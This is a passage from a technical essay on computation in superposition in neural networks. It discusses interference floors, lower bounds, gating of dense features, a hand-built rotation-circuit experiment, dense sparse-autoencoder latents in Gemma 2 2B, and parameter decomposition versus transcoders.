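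When there are many more features than dimensions, the floor is close to 1/D. If s features are on and their leaks are uncorrelated, the squared noise in a read-out is at least s/D on average. With z active circuits and all d neurons on in each, s is zd, so this minimum is zd/D, which equals the squared overlap error of the construction. Another layout could do better only by directing the leaks towards features that rarely occur together. Borobia and colleagues found that random directions already reach the floor. They also measured the dictionaries of 40 published sparse autoencoders and similar matrices, which were between 0.5% and 20% above it.

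This floor depends on the number of active features, s, not the number of active mechanisms. It applies only to linear read-outs, and slower non-linear decoders need less width. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) cites the classical formula of about s·log(m/s) dimensions for s active features out of m, or roughly 900 for 100 out of a million, up to a constant factor. But a layer applies one weight matrix and then one simple function to its input, so it can't run an elaborate decoder in a single step.

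The propagation error is what brings T into the formulas, and it has no comparable floor.

### What the lower bounds for computation say about z

Adler and Shavit proved the first lower bounds for computing in superposition. They showed that for networks with a fixed number of layers and bits per weight, computing m′ ANDs takes on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons, so n neurons can compute at most about n²/log n ANDs. The capacity of the circuit construction also grows with the square of the width.

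The proof relies on the count of output orders described earlier, with a different setting of the weights for each order. To show that two settings differ, Adler and Shavit need a test input on which the settings give different answers. They use one test input for each AND, with only that AND's two features on. Random pairs of features would work poorly because most pairs don't belong to any AND in the list. As Shi and colleagues point out, a network that always output zeros would be right on most random pairs. Adler and Shavit prove that the bound holds even if the network is wrong on almost half of their test inputs.

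On every test input, two features are on and exactly one AND is true, so s is 2 and z is 1. A network that must handle more active gates must still handle these inputs, so the bound applies to it too, but it does not become stricter as z grows. The proof does not involve interference. It places no restrictions on how the outputs are computed from the weights, so it would apply equally to a look-up table. The bound limits the total number of computations, as the parameter count does, and is compatible with hundreds of them being active at once.

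Adler and Shavit also make a remark, which they credit to the complexity theorist Ryan Williams, that comes closer to showing that some kind of sparsity is necessary. If a single layer could compute any list of pairwise ANDs with noticeably fewer neurons than outputs on every input, including those with most features on, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. According to this conjecture, no algorithm can find a perpendicular pair among n lists of zeros and ones much faster than by comparing all the pairs.

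The case for the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture has since weakened. The conjecture follows from the strong exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns how long it takes to decide whether a logical formula can be made true. In October 2026 OpenAI proved that a weaker form of this hypothesis is false, which also refutes the strong form, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains. The conjecture could still be true, but one of the main reasons for believing it is gone. Even if it is true, we can't tell from the remark whether dense features or dense mechanisms make the task hard, because an input with most features on also makes most of the ANDs true.

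### Noise passes wherever signal passes

No proof covers every design, so the case for necessity rests on an informal argument by Linda Linsefors, one of the designers of the June 2025 construction. She expects that in almost any network that computes in superposition over several layers, each circuit will use only a small fraction of the neurons. She argues that a connection that lets signal through also lets noise through, and the neurons of an active circuit must let signal through to be useful. The noise can therefore only be stopped at the other neurons, and there have to be enough of them.

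Her argument is about the number of neurons per circuit, but it also applies to the number of active circuits. In the example with 4,096 neurons, a circuit of width 8 with 16 copies of each neuron uses 128 network neurons, or one in 32. If the circuits are placed at random, 16 active circuits together use about 40% of the layer, and 64 use about 87%. Few neurons are then left to stop the noise, so it passes between inactive circuits almost as if the ReLU had no flat part, and grows by a factor of nearly √(Td/D) per layer.

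The Boolean designs support this reasoning, because the rounding steps that keep their errors from accumulating also use functions that are flat over part of their range. Linsefors also has preliminary results in which networks trained with added noise learned to connect each circuit to only a few neurons.

A network could get around the argument if it had another way to remove noise. Linsefors thinks this would be difficult for networks made only of layers like those in the construction. Language models also have layer normalisation, which rescales the activations to a standard size, and softmax, which can shrink small scores almost to nothing and which attention uses to set how much to read from each earlier token. The designers say these operations might help, but they haven't investigated it. The argument is therefore incomplete for language models, the kind of network most people want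 to understand.

Measurements also appear to conflict with this argument. If neurons that are off have to stop the noise, most neurons should be off most of the time. In the example with four active circuits and four copies of each neuron, at most about 3% of the network's neurons are on. In GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, the neurons in the corresponding layers are on about 20% of the time.

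The designers reply that the low rate is a side effect of building everything from single ReLUs. Two neurons together can compute

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1)

This function is 0 for every x below 0, where both neurons are off, and 1 for every x above 1, where both are on. If an idle circuit keeps x at 1.5, a disturbance of 0.1 doesn't change the output of f, so it doesn't affect later layers, even though both neurons are active. The next layer's bias can subtract the constant 1. Each such unit takes two neurons instead of one, but the designers doubt that this is necessarily less efficient, because f may suit some circuits better and make them narrower. A network could also use different combinations of neurons for different circuits.

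If the reply is right, the share of active neurons tells us little about z, so the 20% in GPT-2 is not evidence against the argument. But the reply also makes the argument harder to test. It still predicts that each circuit relies on only a small share of the neurons, but checking this requires finding the circuits first, which is harder than counting active neurons.

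## Dense features read by mechanisms that are rarely active

In the June 2025 construction, an idle circuit receives an input of zero. A mechanism that reads dense features almost always receives a nonzero input, but it can still stay idle because a ReLU outputs 0 whenever its total input is negative, however large the individual inputs are. Dense features take up room in the network's activations, but they don't have to activate the mechanisms that read them.

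### What a dense feature costs

Suppose F independent features share D dimensions. Each has the value 1 when it is on, which happens with probability p. A bias can cancel the average interference, so only the variation around that average causes errors. By the minimum that Borobia and colleagues proved, the squared leaks into a linear read-out add up to at least F/D − 1 on average, and each leaking feature has a variance of p(1 − p). The typical noise in a read-out is therefore at least

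√((F/D − 1) · p(1 − p))

With twice as many features as dimensions, the noise is 0.1 if each feature is on for 1% of inputs and 0.5 if each is on for half. A threshold halfway between 0 and 1 removes noise of 0.1 almost perfectly, but with noise of 0.5 it gives the wrong value for about one feature in six. Even with only 10% more features than dimensions, the noise is 0.16 for features that are on half the time. Such features need very nearly perpendicular directions, and only about D of these fit in D dimensions.

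The formula also shows that a feature on for 99% of inputs causes no more noise than one on for 1%, because a bias can cancel nearly all of its interference. This works only if the feature has about the same value whenever it is on. Position in a sentence is always present, but its value keeps changing, so a bias can't cancel it.

*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) defines a feature's capacity as the fraction of a dimension that it takes up. For directions of length 1, this is 1 divided by 1 plus the sum of the squared leaks. The capacities can never add up to more than D. In the pentagon of the 2022 toy model, each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 2 × 0.31² + 2 × 0.81²), or 0.4, so the five features together use up both dimensions.

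They then worked out how a small network computing a weighted sum of squares would best divide its capacity among features. The best division depends on the features' kurtosis, which is high for a quantity that usually stays near its average but occasionally moves far from it. If the kurtosis is 3 or less, each feature gets either a whole dimension or nothing. An on-off feature has a kurtosis of 1/(p(1 − p)) − 3, where p is the fraction of inputs it is on for. This is 98 for a feature that is on for 1% of inputs and 1.8 for one that is on for 30%. Features that are on between about 21% and 79% of the time fall below the cut-off, so they should not share dimensions. The exact cut-off is specific to this model, which uses a squared activation function, but networks with other activation functions divided their capacity similarly.

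A network could pack dense features more tightly if it read them in several steps. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the source of the nearly quadratic width for linear read-outs, distinguishes linearly represented features, whose weighted sum gives the activations, from linearly accessible features, each of which can be recovered as a weighted sum of the activations. If a single neuron holds a + 2b, where a and b are each 0 or 1, its four possible values identify both features, but no linear read-out returns a. A later layer can compute a with a few ReLUs. But storing ten features this way takes 1,024 distinguishable values, more than a network with noise of a few per cent has.

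Giving dense features their own dimensions also takes less width than mixing them with the sparse ones. According to *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, a linear read-out that has to work on typical inputs, but not on every possible input, needs a width proportional to k log m, where m is the number of features and k is the number that are on. With 10,000 sparse features and ten of them on, k log m is about 92. Adding 100 features that are on half the time to the same dimensions raises k to 60 and the width to about 553. Giving those 100 features their own dimensions raises the width only to 192. The k log m terms leave out a constant factor, but separate dimensions still take less width unless that factor is well below 1.

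### Needing ten features at once

A hypothetical network has 100 independent features, each with its own direction and each on for half of all inputs. It also has 5,000 mechanisms, each of which acts only if ten particular features are all on.

On an average input, 50 features are on. The probability that all ten of a given mechanism's features are on is (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so about five of the 5,000 mechanisms are active. About 500 mechanisms read each feature, and when that feature is on, only about one of them is active. So s is 50 and z is about 5, even though no feature is sparse.

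Many inactive mechanisms come close to being active. A mechanism can miss exactly one of its ten features in ten ways, each as likely as having all ten on. So on an average input, about 49 mechanisms have nine of their ten features on, and another 220 have eight.

One neuron can detect when all ten features are on by adding them up and subtracting 9, so that it outputs 1 when all ten are on and 0 otherwise. But with nine on, its input is exactly 0, so any positive noise turns it on. Moving the threshold to 9.5 leaves a margin of 0.5 on either side. The neuron also adds up the noise in ten read-outs, so if the errors are independent, its total noise is about 3.2 times that of a single read-out. To keep the margin at three standard deviations, the error in each read-out must have a standard deviation of at most about 0.05. At that noise level, the 49 near misses per input cause a false activation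 in about one input in 15.

By the earlier formula, with noise of 0.05, the network can store its 100 features in 99 dimensions. In 91 dimensions, the noise would be 0.16 and each input would produce about eight false activations, more than the five correct ones. So mechanisms that combine many dense features make private directions even more necessary.

The detectors also can't easily share neurons. Five of a mechanism's ten features are on in a typical input, so an idle detector has a total of about −4.5, give or take 1.6. If a neuron added up the totals of ten detectors, the other nine would obscure the +0.5 from the one whose features were all on. This is consistent with Ryan Williams's remark that computing ANDs with fewer neurons than outputs may be infeasible when most features are on.

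The network can still save neurons in the layers after detection. Suppose each of the 5,000 mechanisms starts with a detector that has its own neuron and continues as a circuit of width 8. The detectors fill a layer of 5,000 neurons and turn 100 dense features into 5,000 sparse signals. The later layers work only with these signals. Without sharing, the circuits would need 40,000 neurons in each of these layers, but they share 5,000. Because only five circuits are active, the propagation error in the second shared layer is about 25%.

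### If the features are correlated

The example depends heavily on the features being independent. Suppose each feature is on with a probability of 60% in half of all inputs and 40% in the other half. Each feature is still on half the time, and the correlation between any two is only 0.04. But the average number of active mechanisms triples to about 15, with about 30 active on one kind of input and fewer than one on the other.

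With probabilities of 90% and 10%, about 1,740 mechanisms are active on half of all inputs and practically none on the rest. The features are as dense as before, but z is now far too large for the mechanisms to share neurons as just described. Feature frequencies alone therefore don't determine how many mechanisms are active. Topics, languages and writing styles make many properties of real text occur together, so a network that relied on conjunctions would need mechanisms whose conditions are not all met by the same kind of text.

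However, correlation can make storage easier. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words that occur in internet texts. The networks arranged words by how often they appear together, so interference between words that were present strengthened the correct reading. The same arrangement could harm a mechanism that has to tell ten features from nine, because the nine that are present would make the missing one look present too. Prieto and colleagues' networks still used ReLUs to avoid such false positives.

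### Gates

A mechanism doesn't have to work out from dense features when to act. It can read a separate signal, called a gate, that is on only when the mechanism is needed. If x is a value between 0 and 1 and the gate g is 0 or 1, the neuron

ReLU(x + g − 1)

outputs x when the gate is on and 0 when it is off. In the story about the princess, x would be "the main character is female", which is on at every word, and g would be "a pronoun may come next".

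When mechanisms are gated, z depends only on how often the gates are on. If each of 5,000 mechanisms has a gate that is on for one input in 1,000, on average five are active, however dense or correlated the values they read. The gates are sparse features, so such a network still needs many sparse signals. But the gates add only about five to s, while the dense features can add hundreds.

Unlike the detectors in the previous example, gated neurons can be shared. The random layer of ANDs by Hänni and his co-authors can be adapted for this purpose. Suppose one dense on-off feature x has 5,000 gated readers, five of whose gates are on. We use 1,000 neurons, each of which adds x to a random 2% of the gates and subtracts 1. About 20 neurons read any given gate, and their average output tells its mechanism what to do:

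| | Gate on | Gate off |
|---|---|---|
| Dense feature on | 1.08 | 0.10 |
| Dense feature off | 0.08 | 0.00 |

Only the mechanisms whose gates are on receive the value of x, and 1,000 neurons replace 5,000. Individual readings vary by about 0.07 around the 0.10 in the table, and a few of the 5,000 may come close to 0.5, so a practical design would need more neurons or a later step that removes small values. The design works because at most one of a neuron's inputs is dense. Each further dense feature needs its own group of neurons, but that group only has to include the gates of the mechanisms that read that feature.

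There is some evidence that language models use gates. In the online discussion of the rotation experiment, a reader pointed to work by Ferrando and colleagues, who found features that represent whether a model recognises a person or thing mentioned in a text. They also found that these features control whether the model looks up facts about that person or thing. The reader added that a single neuron in the first layer of GPT-2 Small does the recognising, and that the look-up it controls is so complex that researchers at Google DeepMind could not work it out. In this one case, a simple signal controls a much larger mechanism.

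### The rotation experiment

*Rotations in Superposition*, published in December 2025, is the fullest test so far of gated circuits that share neurons. The gates are the on-indicators of its rotation circuits. The network's 557 circuits share 1,000 neurons per layer, and without sharing they would need 2,228. Each active circuit rotates its arrow five times in a row. The experimenters chose the weights by hand, so the experiment shows that a network can run these circuits but not whether training would find them.

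They ran the network once with each circuit active alone, then with 55,700 random pairs of circuits and 55,700 random triples. The error is the distance between the correct arrow and the one read from the network. Since the arrows have length 1, an error of 1 is no better than always guessing zero.

The experimenters had also derived a formula for the error. If q is the average squared leak between two circuits, the expected squared error of an active circuit after l rotations is about

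(l − 1)Tq²(z + 8(z − 1)) + 9lq(z − 1)

As in the earlier derivation, part of the error comes back through the idle circuits and the rest comes directly from other active circuits. The 8 and the 9 come from the gates. To let an arrow through, a gate raises both of the arrow's coordinates by 2, which adds a squared signal of 8 to the arrow's squared length of 1, for a total of 9. So eight ninths of the direct interference between active circuits comes from the gating and one ninth from the arrows.

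For the sizes in the experiment, q is about 0.0037. The table compares the errors that the formula predicts with how long the circuits did better than guessing:

| Active circuits | Predicted error after 1, 3 and 5 rotations | Average circuit beats guessing for | Every circuit beats guessing for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0, 0.12, 0.17 | 4 rotations | 2 rotations |
| 2 | 0.18, 0.50, 0.69 | 3 rotations | 1 rotation |
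| 3 | 0.26, 0.70, 0.96 | 3 rotations | none |

The predictions were good while the errors were small. With one active circuit, the predicted error after five rotations is 0.17, but the measured error was at least 1. The formula assumes that noise never turns on a neuron that should be off, but in the later layers it did. Those neurons let more noise through, which turned on more neurons. The experimenters call this a "seizure", a commenter's term, and think it starts in the on-indicators of idle circuits.

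The sizes in the experiment make this plausible. With six copies of each circuit neuron, one active circuit can raise the on-indicator of an idle circuit by at most 1/6 (0.17), below the threshold of 0.25, but two active circuits can raise it by 0.33. About ten of the 555 idle circuits share neurons with both active ones, so their gates begin to open in the first layer.

A reader suggested making the gates more reliable by giving each circuit several on-indicators instead of one, and one of the experimenters agreed that devoting more of the network to the gates might be better. Because the same circuits stay active throughout this task, the network could also store the on-indicators once and copy them from layer to layer. The experimenters chose not to do this because they wanted a method that also works when earlier results determine which circuits are needed later. The reader thought that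 language models may get a good deal of information early on about which circuits they will need, because GPT-2 Small already has a rough summary of what the text is about by the end of its first attention layer.

In the same discussion, one of the experimenters estimated from the charts of measured and predicted errors that the construction works only when T(d/D)² is below 0.004. In the main experiment, it was 557 × (4/1,000)², or 0.0089, more than twice that limit.

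If we rearrange it, the condition is T < 0.004 × (D/d)². Without sharing, a layer holds D/d circuits. Sharing therefore increases the number of circuits only if 0.004 × D/d is greater than 1, which means that the layer must be more than 250 times as wide as a circuit. In the experiment it is exactly 250 times as wide, so at that size the reliable range ends at 250 circuits, the number that would fit on separate neurons. Larger layers do better:

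| Layer width (D) | Circuit width (d) | Circuits on separate neurons | Circuits within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 250 | 250 |
| 4,096 | 8 | 512 | 1,049 |
| 10,000 | 4 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 200 | 160 |

The experimenter likewise concluded that networks small enough to run on a laptop leave little room for superposition. The limit of 0.004 is a rough estimate from results with up to three active circuits and five rotations. More active circuits or more layers would lower it, and a better way of removing noise would raise it.

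The experiment did not test gates on dense features, because idle circuits had arrows of zero as well as on-indicators of zero. The gates only had to block small stray arrows. A single circuit on its own would also block a full-length arrow, since its neurons would receive at most 1 − 1 = 0. But each network neuron serves about 13 circuits, so if all the circuits read the same dense arrow, a neuron would receive about a dozen rotated copies of it from idle circuits. These would add up to noise of about 2.5 times the arrow's length. The design would have to gate the arrow before the circuits rotate it, as in the layer with 5,000 gates, where every reader of a neuron uses the dense feature in the same way.

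### Dense directions in language models

Some of a sparse autoencoder's dictionary entries, or latents, are active on 10% to 50% of tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) showed that this density comes from the language model's activations rather than from the autoencoder's training method. They removed the directions that the dense latents used from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, then trained a new autoencoder on what was left. It learned almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of sparse latents, the new autoencoder learned dense latents again.

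Most of the densest latents come in pairs that point in opposite directions. An autoencoder's latents can't be negative, so it needs two of them to describe a quantity that can be positive or negative. There are therefore fewer dense directions than dense latents. Layer 25 has about 105 dense latents, and the model has 2,304 dimensions, more than enough to give each dense direction its own.

Sun and colleagues could explain fewer than half of the dense latents they found. Some of these latents track how far the current token is from the start of the sentence, paragraph or whole text. Such a value is always present, but a mechanism that predicts full stops, for example, might use it at only a few tokens. That would match the thesis's prediction, although Sun and colleagues did not look for the mechanisms that read the position.

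Other dense latents probably have readers that are always active. One pair in layer 25 affects the model's confidence in its next-token prediction. Removing the pair's direction changed that confidence, but much less when the researchers held the scaling factor of the final normalisation fixed. The model therefore seems to use this direction through normalisation, which operates on every token. Another 21 dense latents in that layer raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a particular letter. The last weight matrix, which turns activations into token scores, can read these latents directly and also operates on every token.

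A group of dense latents in the middle layers is harder to classify because their meaning seems to change with the text. In one text, a pair distinguished facts about a casino from the search for a buyer, and in another it distinguished healthcare from a press conference. When Sun and colleagues pushed the model along such a direction, its continuation moved towards the matching topic in that text. A language model judging the continuations failed to tell which topic they matched in 2% to 5% of cases when it saw examples from the same text, and in 53% to 80% when the examples came from other texts. Sun and colleagues suggest that the model may use these directions as registers that record the current topic. Many mechanisms could read such a register, each only when its own topic came up, but the experiment doesn't show whether they do.

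Deng and colleagues measured how much the dense content matters. On layer 12 of the same model, the dense channel they added to sparse autoencoders had 24 dimensions, about 1% of the total, and reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. Removing the channel's content multiplied the model's next-token loss by 7.5, compared with 2.9 for removing the 787 sparse latents most closely aligned with it. The channel also carried information about the subject of a text. Removing its content reduced accuracy at identifying the subject of exam questions from 98.7% to chance, whereas removing 2,048 subject-related latents made almost no difference.

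Part of this effect may have little to do with the text. Language models produce a few extremely large activations, which draw attention to particular tokens regardless of their meaning. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that these put 78% of the variance in the middle layer of Gemma 2 2B along a single direction. Deng and colleagues identify their dense content with the directions of greatest variance and with unusually large activations, so removing it probably disturbs these activations too. They also found that removing the 24 directions of greatest variance, which nearly coincide with the dense content, multiplied the loss by only 2.8. Small differences in what the researchers remove evidently change the loss a lot, so the factor of 7.5 does not reliably measure how much the model depends on dense features in general.

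The large activations could also create misleading latents. In the autoencoders that Delisle and Tan trained, dozens of latents jointly reconstructed the dominant direction, and the set of latents differed in each training run. This is a reason not to treat every frequently active latent as a feature. But this effect probably explains few of the dense latents in Gemma 2 2B, because Sun and colleagues found only one pair there that lay mostly along the dominant direction.

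Neither Sun and colleagues nor Deng and colleagues counted the mechanisms that read the dense directions, and that number can't be inferred from the average loss. Removing a direction could raise the average loss by the same amount whether it disables one mechanism used on every token or 1,000 mechanisms each used on one token in 1,000. In both cases the feature is dense and important and z averages 1, but T differs by a factor of 1,000. To tell the cases apart, researchers would have to leave the dense direction in place, remove the mechanisms one at a time, and check on which tokens the output changes. Sun and colleagues recommend a step toward such a test, which is to use methods that look for sparsity in circuits or parameters and so don't require the features to be sparse.

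## Features shared by many mechanisms, and mechanisms that read many features

A rare feature can put as much load on a network as a dense one if many mechanisms respond to it. Suppose a network has 10,000 features and about 20 of them are on for any given input, so each is on for about 0.2% of inputs. If each feature drives 50 separate mechanisms and none has a gate, up to 1,000 mechanisms are active at once. The earlier example network has 4,096 neurons per layer and circuits of width 8, so it could hold 512 circuits on separate neurons. The 1,000 active circuits would need 8,000 neurons per layer.

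Sharing neurons doesn't help. If each feature has k readers and each mechanism reads one feature, the network contains T = 10,000k circuits, of which z = 20k are active. By the earlier formula, the propagation error in the second layer is about 0.87k times the signal. With one reader per feature, the error is nearly as large as the signal, and with 50 it is about 44 times as large. The error grows in proportion to k because each additional reader raises both T and z, while the number of active features stays at 20.

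### Gates and merged mechanisms

Gates reduce z here as they do for dense features. If each gate is on for one in 50 of the inputs that contain its feature, about 20 mechanisms are active instead of 1,000. The network would still have too few weights to specify 500,000 separate circuits, and the inactive mechanisms that read the feature would still receive it, which is a problem in itself.

Adler and Shavit call the number of outputs that depend on a feature its influence. One of their algorithms for computing m′ ANDs requires that no feature influence more than m′^(1/4) of them, even though at most two features are on at a time. Each feature can then influence ten outputs if the network computes 10,000 ANDs, and about 32 if it computes a million. The limit is needed because each active feature sends a signal to the neurons that compute its outputs, and a neuron that receives signals from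 both active features responds as if their AND were one of those the network should compute. If each feature influences k outputs and there are about √m′ neurons, roughly k²/√m′ neurons respond by accident, ignoring logarithmic factors. This number stays near one only if k is at most m′^(1/4). A feature could influence 50 outputs only if the network computed more than six million ANDs. Features with more influence need a different algorithm.

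A network can also replace several similar mechanisms with one, as in the suggestion that every look-up ending in "Paris" could use the same neurons. Suppose many of the 500,000 mechanisms do the same thing for different features, and the network keeps one copy that any of those features can switch on. If the features are independent, the numbers change as follows:

| Features that can switch on each mechanism | Mechanisms in total (T) | Active on average (z) | Propagation error, as a multiple of the signal |
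|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,000 | 44 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 991 | 14 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 907 | 4.2 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 432 | 0, on separate neurons |

Merging like this cuts T a hundredfold but hardly changes z, because a merged mechanism runs whenever any of its features is on. In the last row, the 500 remaining mechanisms fit on separate neurons, so it no longer matters that most of them are active, but the network is also no longer computing in superposition.

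Merging the readers of a single feature does lower z. Suppose each of a feature's 50 readers only reads the feature's direction v and writes its own direction, u₁ to u₅₀. Their matrices u₁vᵀ, …, u₅₀vᵀ add up to (u₁ + … + u₅₀)vᵀ, which also reads one direction and writes one. It is then doubtful that there were ever 50 mechanisms. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, by Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, suggests that parts of the weights that inputs repeatedly use together may belong to the same mechanism. The 50 readers count as separate mechanisms only if some inputs need one without the others, or if each then performs its own nonlinear computation.

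Merging mechanisms that are never active together changes T but not z. In one version of Alex Gibson's error-free construction, 64 circuits share layers of 21 neurons, and only one circuit runs at a time. Bushnaq and colleagues point out that the circuits fall into groups of eight that start from or end at the same neurons, so each group's eight matrices add up to a single matrix of rank one. We can describe the layer as 64 mechanisms or as eight, and z is 1 either way. Bushnaq and colleagues prefer the description with 64, because each of the eight merged pieces contains more machinery than the layer uses on any one input.

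Shared machinery also makes noise harder to control, because errors in similar circuits can add up systematically, as *Circuits in Superposition 2* warns. In *Rotations in Superposition*, an active circuit leaks an average of about 2.2% of its signal into each of the other circuits, and none of the leaks is negative. If all 557 circuits apply the same weights to what they receive, the signal that leaks out and back adds up to 557 × 0.022², or about 27% of the original. With unrelated weights, the returning signals would largely cancel and leave about 9%. If three circuits are active and their signals have the same sign, the error triples to about 80% with the same weights but rises only to 15% with unrelated weights.

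The experimenters avoided this by balancing the shared part of the large matrix, where all entries that don't connect copies of the same circuit have the same small negative value. They could calculate this value because they had chosen all the weights. A trained network would have to learn something equivalent.

### Why "Einstein" points towards physics

Shared mechanisms might also explain why some features have similar directions. In one sparse autoencoder, the direction of the Einstein latent was close to the directions of latents for German topics, physics and famous people. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* argues that the Einstein direction points towards physics because the network applies its physics mechanisms to whatever lies along that direction.

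Suppose the physics mechanisms all read a direction p, and the direction for Einstein is 0.5p plus parts for "German", "famous" and whatever is specific to him. A text that mentions Einstein then sends these mechanisms a signal of 0.5, so the network doesn't need separate copies of them for Einstein. In a model that only stores features, the same overlap would be interference. With 20 physicists and 50 physics mechanisms, overlapping directions let the network use 50 mechanisms instead of 1,000.

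A shared mechanism can be active far more often than any of the latents that drive it. If 1,000 physics-related latents are each active on 0.01% of tokens, and no two are active on the same token, a mechanism that responds to all of them is active on 10% of tokens. A sparse autoencoder would show the 1,000 very sparse latents but not the much denser mechanism they drive.

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* did not test this explanation. The directions for Einstein and physics could also overlap because the two often occur together, even if no mechanism acts on both. Prieto and colleagues' networks only had to store words, yet they gave similar directions to words that often occur together. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers could remove the weights that process physics and check whether the model's predictions about Einstein get worse.

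### One mechanism for many features

If any one of many features can switch on a mechanism, the mechanism runs much more often than each feature occurs. With 100 independent features that are each on for 1% of inputs, the mechanism runs on 63% of inputs, and with 300 such features it runs on 95%. Sparse features can therefore produce a mechanism that is active nearly all the time, unlike the earlier example, where dense features produced rarely active mechanisms because each mechanism required a conjunction of ten features.

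*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* contains a very small example of this. It takes the five-feature toy model of 2022 and inserts a two-by-two identity matrix, which returns its input unchanged, in the middle. The paper's method split the first weight matrix into five pieces, one for each feature, and the identity matrix into two. These two pieces are arbitrary, since the projections onto any two perpendicular directions add up to the identity matrix. Almost every input needs both pieces, so it makes sense to count them as one mechanism of rank two.

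If we split the identity matrix into five pieces, each reading one feature's direction and writing it back, even an input with a single feature would need all five, which is worse than needing two. For the five directions of a pentagon, the pieces at full strength add up to 2.5 times the identity matrix, so each would have to be scaled to 0.4. Each piece would then return only 40% of its own feature. The other four would supply the remaining 60%, because each reads part of that feature's direction too.

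Removing the identity matrix gives back the original toy model, which produces the same outputs without an always-active mechanism. The number of active mechanisms therefore depends on the steps the weights carry out, and we can't work it out from the network's inputs and outputs alone.

A larger toy model in the same paper has 50 neurons and learns to compute x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 sparse features. The method split the neurons' input matrix into 100 pieces, one per feature. It split their output matrix into 50 pieces that appear to work together as a single mechanism of rank 50, even when only one feature is on. The older method from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* had split the output matrix into about 100 pieces, one per feature. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* attributes the older result to a poor setting for how many pieces could be active, and its own pieces reproduce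 the network's computation more cleanly. If this is right, the older method found sparse mechanisms in the output matrix because its settings required them.

Time of day gives a more natural example. Suppose a network represents the time as an arrow (x, y) on a 24-hour dial, where each hour is 15 degrees. To find the time three hours later, it turns the arrow by 45 degrees:

(x, y) → (0.71x − 0.71y, 0.71x + 0.71y)

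The same four weights work for every time. If we describe the arrow as 24 features, one for each hour, each is on for about 4% of inputs that contain a time. The rotation reads all 24, and the network uses it whenever it has to add three hours. We could also describe the arrow as one two-dimensional feature that is on whenever the input contains a time. Either way, one feature is active when there is a time, but the 24 features are sparse, while the two-dimensional feature is as common as times are in the inputs.

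*SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis* discusses the finding that a language model represents the days of the week on a circle, and stresses that they are in the right order. If the days are evenly spaced, one seventh of a turn would take each day to the next, so a single rotation could replace seven separate look-ups. But the circle alone doesn't show that the model uses such a rotation, and neither would a list of seven sparse latents.

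### Feature splitting

A transcoder can approximate the three-hour rotation with a separate unit for each hour. One unit activates at nine o'clock and outputs twelve o'clock, and another activates at ten o'clock and outputs one o'clock. With 24 units and only one active at a time, the answer can be wrong by up to half an hour. With 96 units, the largest error falls to seven and a half minutes. The larger transcoder is more accurate and just as sparse, but the network still has only one rotation.

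Larger dictionaries replace broad latents with narrower ones, which researchers call feature splitting. Bushnaq and colleagues note that in the extreme case, a transcoder could have one latent for every data point in its training set. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* makes the same argument about any linear map with d dimensions. A transcoder can describe the map with more and more latents, but in the weights the map is a single component of rank d. Adding components can't improve on that description, because the components must sum to the original weights.

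In the pentagon example, a transcoder could imitate the identity matrix with five full-strength units, using one at a time, and the units would not have to sum to that matrix. As pieces of the weights, the same five would together produce an output 2.5 times too large. They would also fail another requirement of Bushnaq and colleagues' method, that the output stay correct when any of the supposedly unneeded pieces remain on.

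They tested whether their method avoids splitting in practice by decomposing a small language model four times, allowing between about 19,000 and 156,000 pieces. Every run used between 6,500 and 7,000 pieces, counting those active at least once in a million tokens. By contrast, transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents used nearly all their latents. The stable count is good evidence against splitting in this model, because it shows that the number of pieces found does not simply reflect the number allowed, but the method could still be finding the wrong pieces.

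Researchers disagree about how to choose the right decomposition. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) argue in *Weights Read and Write Features* that a weight matrix can be decomposed in many ways, and that the weights alone don't determine which decomposition the model uses. They therefore learn a sparse dictionary of activations alongside the decomposition and let each latent switch one piece of the weights on or off. In this framework, a transcoder is a special case of parameter decomposition.

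Cao and colleagues' pieces are easier to interpret in larger models. For one matrix of Gemma 2 2B, a language model picked the odd one out of five text examples 62% of the time with their method, but only 20% of the time with Bushnaq and colleagues' method, which is no better than chance. However, Cao and colleagues fix the average number of active pieces at 32 per token. If the matrix contained a map of rank 100 that every token needed, their method would have to replace it with narrower pieces for different inputs, much as the transcoder does with the hours. Finding pieces that are easy to interpret therefore doesn't rule out a mechanism that is always on.

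### Red squares

A layer's activations don't always show which features a network uses, either. Suppose a layer stores an object's colour as c, which is 1 for red and −1 for blue, and its shape as q, which is 1 for a square and −1 for a circle. In one network, the next layer has a neuron that computes ReLU(c), which is positive for every red object. In another, it has a neuron that computes ReLU(c + q − 1), which is positive only for red squares. The two networks have the same activations in the layer that stores c and q, but the first uses colour as a separate, or factored, feature, while the second uses the composed feature "red square".

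A sparse autoencoder trained only on this layer will learn the same latents for both networks. It can represent the four kinds of object with four composed latents, one of which is active at a time, or with "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", two of which are active at a time. Training for sparsity favours the composed latents, even if the network never uses the combinations.

Sparsity can also favour the factored description. If an input contains three colours and three shapes in every combination, nine composed latents are on but only six factored ones. In either case, which description the autoencoder learns doesn't depend on what later layers read. A commenter on *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy* made a similar point about the training data. If x and y are perpendicular directions of equal length, x + y and x − y are also perpendicular and span the same plane,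 and the autoencoder's data don't show which pair the experimenters started from.

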